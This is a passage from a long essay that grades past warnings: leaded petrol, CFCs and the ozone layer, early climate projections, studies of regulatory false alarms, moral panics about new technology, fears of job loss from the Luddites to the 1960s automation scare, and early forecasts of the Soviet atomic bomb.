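Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe a warning from 1922, when a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General asked GM whether it had considered the effect of small daily doses. Midgley replied that GM had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. This forecast could be checked, and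 it was wrong, since Philadelphia's air held 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms of lead per cubic metre in 1977. The level fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 by 1980 as cars burned less leaded fuel.

In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that handled the lead additive for petrol began hallucinating, and five died within days. At least six more died at the other two sites that handled the additive. New York State banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington.

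Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, argued that no rule could make the fuel safe. An inspector could control conditions inside a factory, she said, "but how can you control the whole country?"

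The industry's speakers had opened the conference by arguing that America's progress depended on the additive, that all innovation carries risk, and that the dead workers had been careless. They also said that people in the street would breathe far less lead than people in the plant. That was true, but it did not show that the smaller dose was safe. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, gave the industry its best evidence when he said that nobody had reported a poisoned motorist after 27 months of sales. But lead builds up in the body, so 27 months was too short a test. A week earlier, Hayhurst had written privately that he could "quite agree" with a government scientist who wanted to keep lead away from the public, but that he feared human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

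Neither side had measured the effects of years of low exposure. Henderson and Hamilton relied on what doctors knew about lead poisoning from factory work and house paint, and on the fact that lead accumulates in the body. The committee appointed after the conference had little more evidence. In seven months it examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and in 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not do so, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM paid for all the research on the additive.

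Robert Kehoe, the industry's main scientist, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. His critics objected that the second group had been breathing the fumes too, so he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them as well. It was 1965 before the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that "normal" lead levels were far above natural ones. By his team's estimate, modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

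In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol to protect health, 48 years after Henderson's warning. By then lead was also a problem for carmakers, because it ruined the catalytic converters that new pollution rules required. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and house paint in this period, so petrol does not explain the whole fall. The timing suggests that it explains much of it, because between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half and average blood lead fell by 37%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

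### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they do not burn or poison people. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic. He wrote in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would eventually go. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

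Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so its loss would harm people everywhere.

When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs. Producers called the idea an unproven hypothesis, and in 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Estimates of the eventual loss changed considerably as chemists measured the reactions better. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984, when a sceptic could fairly say that the danger seemed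 to be shrinking.

The next year Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, a drop that no model had predicted. Chemists later found that reactions on icy cloud particles in the polar winter turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone much faster. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but the worst damage came sooner, and in a different place, than anyone expected.

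In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production despite industry forecasts of high costs. They later agreed to a complete phase-out, which rich countries largely finished by 1996. The treaty came 13 years after the warning. CFCs were easier to deal with than lead in some ways, because few companies made them and the ozone hole was hard to dismiss.

The warning was partly self-defeating, because governments acted and so prevented the largest losses. The case meets the conditions for a self-defeating warning unusually well, since the treaty restricted the chemicals that Molina and Rowland had named and there is a detailed estimate of what would have happened without it. Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year (*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons had not been regulated?*, 2009).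 In their model, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. The actual global loss peaked at around 5% in the 1990s. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

The health benefits are less certain, because they also depend on how people would have behaved in stronger sunlight. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The warning still came partly true despite the action it prompted, because the ozone hole did appear. Molina and Rowland would therefore count as right even if the treaty were ignored.

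### Early climate projections

Molina and Rowland based their warning on chemistry, and climate scientists similarly based their forecasts on physics. These forecasts are easier to check than most warnings because they give a temperature for each year. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten agreed with it, within the margin of error.

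A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than its authors assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather's team calculated the warming that each model implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = F × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the projected warming, ΔF is the projected change in forcing (the extra energy trapped, in watts per square metre), and F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7. They compared the result with the same ratio from observations. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

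The best-known projection, which the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, shows the difference. His middle scenario gave about 50% more warming than occurred, mainly because methane and CFCs increased less than he had assumed. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the Montreal Protocol, which prevented the worst ozone loss by cutting CFC use, helped keep warming below his projection.

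The projections had an average skill score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. A forecast of no change was reasonable in 1970, since global temperature had barely risen for 30 years. By 2000, anyone could have beaten it by extending the recent trend. The early projections are therefore more impressive than the later ones, even where their scores are similar.

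*The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) found 44 scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 that pointed to warming and only seven that pointed to cooling. Some magazines in the 1970s did predict a new ice age, and a few scientists thought that dust and smoke might cool the planet. People who doubt climate warnings often recall the press predictions. A grader who scored only the magazine stories would record a false alarm and miss the sound warning in the research.

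Exxon's scientists also forecast global warming well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 in internal documents and journals. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, and the mean skill score was 72%. Supran and Oreskes were already prominent critics of the company, but they applied much the same tests as Hausfather's team.

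Exxon's scientists used the same physics as everyone else, so their success adds little to the evidence that the models were sound. It is more useful as evidence about the company, whose chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that climate science was not good enough to make reasonable predictions. The Exxon documents, like Hayhurst's letter of 1925, are a reason to look for what a company's experts say in private when judging its public reassurances.

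All these scores are for temperature. Forecasting the harm from a warmer climate also requires assumptions about farming, wealth and how people will adapt, and Ehrlich's famine forecast shows how wrong such assumptions can be.

### The European collection

The warnings about lead, ozone and climate proved right, and people who collect past warnings choose cases like these. The largest collection comes from the European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU agency. Its first volume, in 2001, had 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene, mad cow disease and the ozone hole. The second volume added leaded petrol, mercury, the insecticide DDT and others.

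The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers cases proposed by its editor, an editorial team, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health scientists. The agency asked people who had already studied each case closely to write about it, then sent their chapters to outside reviewers. Some of the writers had taken part in the events they described. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, had published a study in 1979 linking lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ, and the lead industry had attacked him for it.

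These histories are good evidence of how warnings come to be ignored. People repeatedly treated a lack of studies as proof of safety, as Midgley did in 1922, or counted only deaths and severe illness as harm. But nearly all the cases fall into the "sound warnings" cell of the four-cell table, because the people who selected them already knew how they had ended. The collection therefore can't show how often warnings are right, or that an industry's denial is a sign of danger. Companies also deny harm when there is none. In the 1970s, for example, the makers of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, correctly said that it did not cause cancer in people.

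The second volume also covered warnings that nobody could yet score, including one that mobile phones might cause brain tumours. A 2024 review by Karipidis and colleagues, commissioned by the World Health Organization, found that phones probably do not raise the risk of brain cancer. Including unsettled warnings makes a collection fairer only if somebody later goes back to score them.

### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

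While preparing the first volume, the EEA's editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, and received none they considered suitable. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched for such cases to test a common objection to the precautionary principle, that it leads to many needless rules. Under this principle, governments should sometimes act against a danger before they have proof of it.

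The researchers used published work and interviews to gather 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. Most came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. The researchers checked each case against the conclusions of international scientific bodies or, where there were none, against national reviews and journal articles.

A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95% on a scale used by climate scientists) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner in the EEA's second volume, divides the full list of cases as follows.

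| Category | Cases | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones; genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | Measles vaccine and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | Nuclear power; hair dyes and cancer |
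| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Met both conditions | Saccharin; food irradiation; swine flu; corn blight |

Saccharin had caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American packets carried a warning. Scientists later found that the way it caused cancer in rats does not seem to apply to people. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young, but later reviews found such food safe to eat. The other two cases were not about technologies. In one, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to be severe again, but the disease did much less damage than it had the year before.

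The swine flu warning did the most harm. After an outbreak at an army base in 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal. The rate was between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 among vaccinated people, and less than one in a million among unvaccinated people.

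The rate of false alarms, four out of 88, is very low in large part because the definition leaves out every alarm on which no regulator acted. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led many parents to refuse the vaccine, and measles spread again in Britain. Hansen and Tickner agree that large studies refuted the claim, but they count it as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but the case is plainly a false alarm when judging how far to trust warnings. The definition also excludes costly rules against real but tiny risks, which the critics complain about too.

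In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the idea of testing the precautionary principle against history, but argued that the study had labelled many uncertain risks as real. In his view, it had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He said it had also taken an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. He wrote that a study using such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why this one found so few false positives.

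Some entries on the list support him. One of the 28 "real risks" is the benzene found in Perrier mineral water in 1990. The US Food and Drug Administration estimated that drinking half a litre a day for years might add one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, and called this negligible. Another is homocysteine, a substance in the blood that doctors had linked to heart disease. In large trials since then, lowering it with vitamins has not prevented heart attacks.

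Hansen and his co-authors published a reply in the same journal. In their later chapter, Hansen and Tickner conceded that sorting the cases involved some subjective judgment and that other researchers might classify some differently. They said they had tried to make the analysis transparent enough for others to repeat, and they stood by their main findings.

Cox's objection makes the figure of four look like a minimum. The 32 undecided cases add to the doubt, because it is much harder to show that something is harmless than to show that someone suspects it of causing harm. If all 32 turned out to be needless rules, the count would rise from 4 to 36. But Cox's criticism does little to support the critics' lists, which include the ozone hole, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The critics were badly wrong to call those warnings false, and their other examples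 need checking before anyone relies on them.

Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with harms that regulators missed. Their evidence can't support that comparison because the two sets of cases weren't drawn from a common pool. Critics of regulation picked most of the 88 cases, and a group worried about neglected hazards picked the missed harms.

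A better approach is to choose cases without regard to how they ended. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur of Syracuse University did this. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified, and checked which of the warnings had proved true. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. The exact ratio is uncertain with only 31 cases, and a list of controversies still leaves out harms that nobody warned about.

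## Fears for jobs, minds and morals

There seems to be no sample like Mazur's for fears about work, children and morals. Most people know these fears from collections of old newspaper clippings, such as the Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter about "technophobia and moral panics". Jason Feifer (2018), who spent years reading such clippings for the Pessimists Archive podcast, concluded that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong".

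The Pessimists Archive has found fears that machines would take people's jobs in every decade since the 1920s. In 1922 Raymond Fosdick, who later became president of the Rockefeller Foundation, asked whether education could "run fast enough" for people to beat the machines. *Time* wrote about "The Automation Jobless" in 1961. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin predicted a "workless world" in *The End of Work*. American unemployment averaged 4% in 2000, the lowest in three decades.

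These examples support a serious argument that public alarm is little help in picking out harmful technologies. If people become alarmed about nearly every new technology, they are almost as likely to be alarmed by a harmless one as by a harmful one, so the likelihood ratio of their alarm is close to 1.

But clippings can't establish that, because the archive's supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", and an old fear that came true would not serve that purpose. Even so, some of the fears on such lists were reasonable. The World Economic Forum (2016) mentions a Victorian belief that the telephone would cause deafness and another that sulphurous vapours were asphyxiating passengers on the London Underground. The telephone did not make people deaf, but the Underground did run steam trains through tunnels. A government committee investigated the foul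 air in 1897, and electric trains replaced most of the steam trains in 1905.

The archive also quotes President Dwight Eisenhower, who said in 1955 that fears of automation had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless". But the wages of Britain's hand-loom weavers collapsed during that period, soon after 1805.

### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) tried to explain why such alarms keep returning. She described a four-stage cycle named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever.

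The first is panic creation, in which a technology spreads quickly, especially among children, and adults connect it with something that already worries them. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She wrote that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Orben thinks people panic more easily because they assume that technology shapes society and that society can do little about it. She cites a study in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an unstoppable force.

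In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians win credit for defending children and leave scientists to find the answers. Orben's main example is the campaign against comic books, which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed in 1954 for juvenile delinquency. New restrictions followed, but teenage aggression continued. Carol Tilley, who later read Wertham's papers, found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence. Orben also suggests that investigating comics helped Senator Estes Kefauver run for president. This is less convincing, because he had already run in 1952, after his televised hearings on organised crime.

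Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers first ask whether the new technology as a whole harms children in general, and only later ask which content affects which children. Film researchers were looking at age, sex and past experience in 1933, and a radio researcher at age in 1941. Yet others asked the broad question again about television, video games and smartphones. One researcher complained as early as 1951 that "we seem to go through the same stages". Orben blames a lack of theory that would let people apply what they had learned about one medium to the next.

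In the last stage, the research comes too late to guide policy, and people start worrying about a newer technology. Hardly anyone now asks politicians to do something about radio drama. Orben thinks many parents would be delighted if their children listened to it instead of looking at their phones.

Her evidence is well-chosen examples, nearly all from media that children use. They show that the cycle happens but not how often, because she doesn't count technologies that caused no panic. She criticizes research into the fears as slow and wasteful, but she doesn't claim that the fears were false. In her account, people usually stop worrying because something newer comes along, whether or not anyone has shown that the old technology was harmless. If she is right, the fading of a fear is very weak evidence that it was mistaken.

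### Whether it happened, and whether it was bad

The essay *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025) argues that many predictions people now mock described real changes that later generations stopped minding. A list of old fears doesn't distinguish these predictions from ones whose feared effects never occurred.

A sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon, a Catholic priest worried about his church, told his flock that "we must root out printing or printing will root us out". His forecast was good. Parliament outlawed the Mass in 1559, and printing seems to have been an important cause of the Reformation, though only one of them. The economist Jared Rubin found that European cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Most of the vicar's countrymen's descendants don't share his horror at the result, and Brookings' *History's message about regulating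 AI* includes his warning among the old stories "we chuckle at".

The table grades four fears on both questions.

| Fear | Did it happen? | Was it bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Printing would ruin scribes and spread lewd books | Yes | Yes for scribes; few people now mind the books |
| Novels would make the young addicted, reckless and immoral | Mass reading, yes; moral ruin, no good evidence | Most parents now want more of the reading |
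| Television would displace reading and dull the mind | Some displacement, probably; dulling, probably not | Many people still regret the lost reading |
| The telephone would destroy privacy | In part | Yes, and people changed the law and the equipment |

In the early 1470s, Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe, appealed to the ruler of Venice about printing. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts his complaints that cheap printed books were teaching young girls sin from Ovid, and that writers like him lived like beasts while the printers guzzled wine. Ovid's work is still available to girls, and copying books by hand did die out as a trade.

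The evidence on novels is thinner. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, Leipzig banned it for fear that readers would copy the hero's suicide. A few reportedly did, but no reliable count shows a wave of suicides.

Researchers have tested the fears about television more carefully. In the 1970s a team led by Tannis MacBeth Williams studied a Canadian town that had no television until 1973. Its younger pupils read better than those in similar towns with television, and the advantage disappeared after television arrived. That result comes from only one town, whereas the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s. They found that watching it before school age had, if anything, slightly raised teenagers' test scores.

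Early telephone operators could listen to calls, and so could neighbours who shared a line. In 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal agents could tap a telephone line without a warrant, a ruling it overturned in 1967. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles", from portable cameras to drones, in which people worry about a device and then come to accept it. People worried less about the telephone partly because they got used to it, but also because some of the problem was fixed when automatic exchanges replaced the operators and courts restricted wiretaps.

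Changes in how people value a technology's effects are hard to judge because the people judging have changed too. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe it corrupts the young. The finding doesn't show whether experience corrects an ignorant fear or whether people who grow up with a technology can't see what they lost. Fears about work mostly avoid this difficulty because people still think losing half their wages is harmful.

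### Weavers, Luddites and spinners

From the 1770s, spinning machines supplied Britain with cheap cotton yarn, which people still wove by hand, mostly at home. Demand for weavers rose, and they earned well. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) argues that their high wages made it worth developing a machine to replace them. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It could compete partly because factory owners ran it for longer hours and paid women less to operate it.

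A hand-loom weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Weavers petitioned Parliament for help, describing ruin that had already begun. The economist David Ricardo was more optimistic in 1819, when he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress persuaded him, though they have no direct record of this.

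The early harm to hand-loom weavers would not have shown up in a count of jobs. Their number rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level into the early 1830s, before falling to about 43,000 by 1850. Even before that decline, they were working longer hours for less food. A parliamentary committee averaged the amounts of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat that a weaver's weekly income could buy, and found that the average fell from 281 lb around 1800 to 103 lb by 1818–25.

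Machines can't have caused all of the early fall, since Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept joining the trade, and soldiers came home from the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 looking for work. After 1820 the power loom was clearly the main cause. By the mid-1820s one boy with two power looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of them.

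Many of the Luddites, who broke machines in the 1810s, were stocking knitters in the Midlands or croppers in Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. They believed machines would soon destroy the value of their skills. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital crime, although Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most. The croppers were right about their own trade. The historian E. P. Thompson quotes figures from 1817 showing that 1,170 of 3,378 Yorkshire croppers had no work and another 1,445 worked only part-time.

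A much larger group lost its work with less public notice. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that in 1770 hand-spinning employed 8% of the British population, about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Economists at the time considered the change painless because many former spinners near the cotton mills found work as weavers. Women who had spun wool or flax in farming villages had fewer alternatives. In an 1834 government survey, 34% of responding parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none.

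Schneider has no unemployment statistics for the period, and a growing population and changes in farming may also have reduced women's work. But he compared places that appear both in the survey and in accounts from around 1770. More than 40% had spinning in the earlier period, and none reported any in 1834. By 1851 less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

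The Economist looked at the whole economy in May 2026 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest. Wages grew slowly, but no more slowly than in the half-century before. The population nearly tripled over the same period, so jobs roughly kept pace. These figures are strong evidence against a general collapse of work, and they are compatible with what Schneider found in the villages.

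### Keynes's "new disease"

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that the world was suffering from "a new disease", technological unemployment, but two sentences later he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He was attacking pessimism in the essay, and forecast that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high and people might work about fifteen hours a week. Brookings' *For the last time, robots do not cause unemployment* nevertheless quotes the "new disease" remark as a brilliant man's lapse into technophobia, and the Pessimists Archive also includes it.

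At first unemployment got far worse, reaching about a quarter of the American workforce in 1933. Keynes and most later economists blamed a collapse in spending rather than machines. The war years support that explanation, since American unemployment fell to about 1% in 1944 even though factories had better machines than in 1930.

Keynes's long-range forecast was for 2030. He was right about living standards, since income per person in Britain had already more than quadrupled by 2008. But full-time employees still work much closer to forty hours a week than the fifteen he predicted.

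### The automation scare of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They wrote that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". They argued that jobs would no longer provide enough people with an income, so the government should guarantee one to everybody. They set no date but wrote as though the change was already happening.

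Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964. American unemployment was about 5.0% that month and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014). It was also below 4% in June 2019 (World Economic Forum, 2019). Over those 55 years, the number of Americans in work rose from 69 million to 157 million.

Productivity figures are also evidence against the memorandum. If machines were rapidly replacing people, output per hour should have grown faster. It had been growing by about 3% a year since 1947, but in the two decades after 1973 it grew only about half as fast.

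The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress took a calmer view in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The New York Review of Books observed that only two of the commission's fourteen members were economists. Another member, IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., refused to endorse any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

The commission's reasoning started from simple arithmetic. If working hours stay the same, keeping unemployment steady requires

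growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force

The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Productivity was growing by about 3% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, so spending and output had to grow by nearly 5% a year to keep unemployment from rising, even without a sudden leap in automation. The commission therefore wanted the government to keep total demand growing.

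The forecast covered the next ten years, and its accuracy depends on which year one checks. Unemployment was 4.9% in 1973 but 8.5% in 1975, during a recession that followed a steep rise in oil prices. Total employment is a better test of whether machines were abolishing jobs, and it rose from 69 million in 1964 to 86 million in 1975.

The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, acknowledged in the introduction that coal-mining employment had fallen by 46% in seven years, devastating Appalachia. New farm machinery had pushed many Black workers off the land, and they reached the cities just as less skilled factory jobs were disappearing. The commission recommended public jobs for people who could find no other work and a minimum income for families. Congress never enacted a general minimum income.

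The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. About 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, compared with 89% in 2019. Economists disagree about how much of this decline technology caused, since imports and disability benefits may also have contributed. Women's employment rose so much over the same period that the decline among men doesn't show in the national total.

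### Trades and totals

Weavers and croppers who feared for their own trades were largely right, while those who expected a whole country to run out of work have so far been wrong. When a machine saves labour, a trade keeps its jobs only if demand for its product grows enough to make up for it. If a machine cuts the work needed for a pound of yarn by 90%, people must buy ten times as much yarn to keep the same number of spinners busy. By Schneider's figures, productivity in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Demand for yarn grew enormously, but not enough to save the spinners' jobs.

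Other trades can still gain, because cheaper yarn created work for weavers and people who spend less on cloth can buy other goods. But Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this doesn't guarantee higher wages. How much employers will pay depends on how much an additional worker adds to output, and a machine can reduce that amount even while it raises average output per worker. Wages recover more reliably when an industry also creates new tasks for people, which didn't happen on a large scale in Britain until after about 1850. Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

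Job counts can also mislead, depending on when they are taken. Brookings cites cash machines as a reassuring case, because banks used the savings to open more branches and hire more staff. The number of American bank tellers grew for decades after cash machines appeared, but it has fallen by about a third since 2010.

The best evidence on what happens to displaced workers comes from telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940, the American company AT&T replaced most of the operators in more than half of its network with automatic switches. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced operators through census records. Young women who entered the workforce afterwards were just as likely to have jobs as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years later, the women who had been operators when the switches arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not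 working.

In each of these recoveries, people moved to work that machines could not yet do. Ricardo wrote in a letter of June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that people then did, "there would be no demand for labour". None of the technologies that people feared in 1821, 1930 or 1964 came close to doing all the work that people did.

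## Warnings of catastrophe

Some warnings concern a single disaster that could kill millions of people before anyone can learn from it. Job losses, by contrast, happen gradually, and a government that has misjudged them can change course. Nuclear weapons are the best case to study because people made written forecasts about them from the start. Those forecasts covered several questions, including how soon rivals would build a bomb, how many countries would follow and whether there would be a nuclear war, so they need separate grades.

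### The arms race and the Soviet bomb

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, finished a secret report for the government. One of them was Szilard, who had conceived of the chain reaction. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, largely because the scientists thought that, without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even. The scientists argued that secrecy would not help for long, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science. They thought cornering the world's uranium would not help either, because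 the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and probably had some of its own.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima, and it did have usable uranium. The forecast about catching up with the United States is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans did, but did not have as many warheads until the late 1970s.

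The Franck Report was less accurate about strategy and public opinion. It called scattering America's cities and industry the only apparent protection against sudden attack. The United States did not do this and came to rely on the threat of retaliation, which the report had expected to be a weak defence. The report also doubted that Americans would support using the bomb first, but 85% approved of the bombings in an August 1945 Gallup poll. It underestimated the bomb as well, predicting that one equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ready in ten years. The first test, in July 1945, released about that much energy only a month after the report.

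American intelligence analysts had four more years to study the question, but their estimates were less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and that by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test and, according to the National Security Archive, again in September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible".

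The analysts' main mistake was to trust pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the analysts could see no other use for so much of it. They calculated that 30 tons could yield up to 60 tons of uranium, then decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a programme that size.

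Gordin found in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1948 he wrote that they could not do it in under a decade even with the complete American blueprints, according to War on the Rocks. Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, thought three might be enough, according to Time's *World War III Preview*.

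Groves knew how hard it was to build the factories and that a secret Anglo-American trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but did not allow for Stalin, who could force a ruined economy to overcome them. If so, the physicists were partly lucky. Gordin also points out that many people said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1949, without saying when the five years began or whether "having the bomb" meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile.

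### Kennedy's twenty nuclear powers

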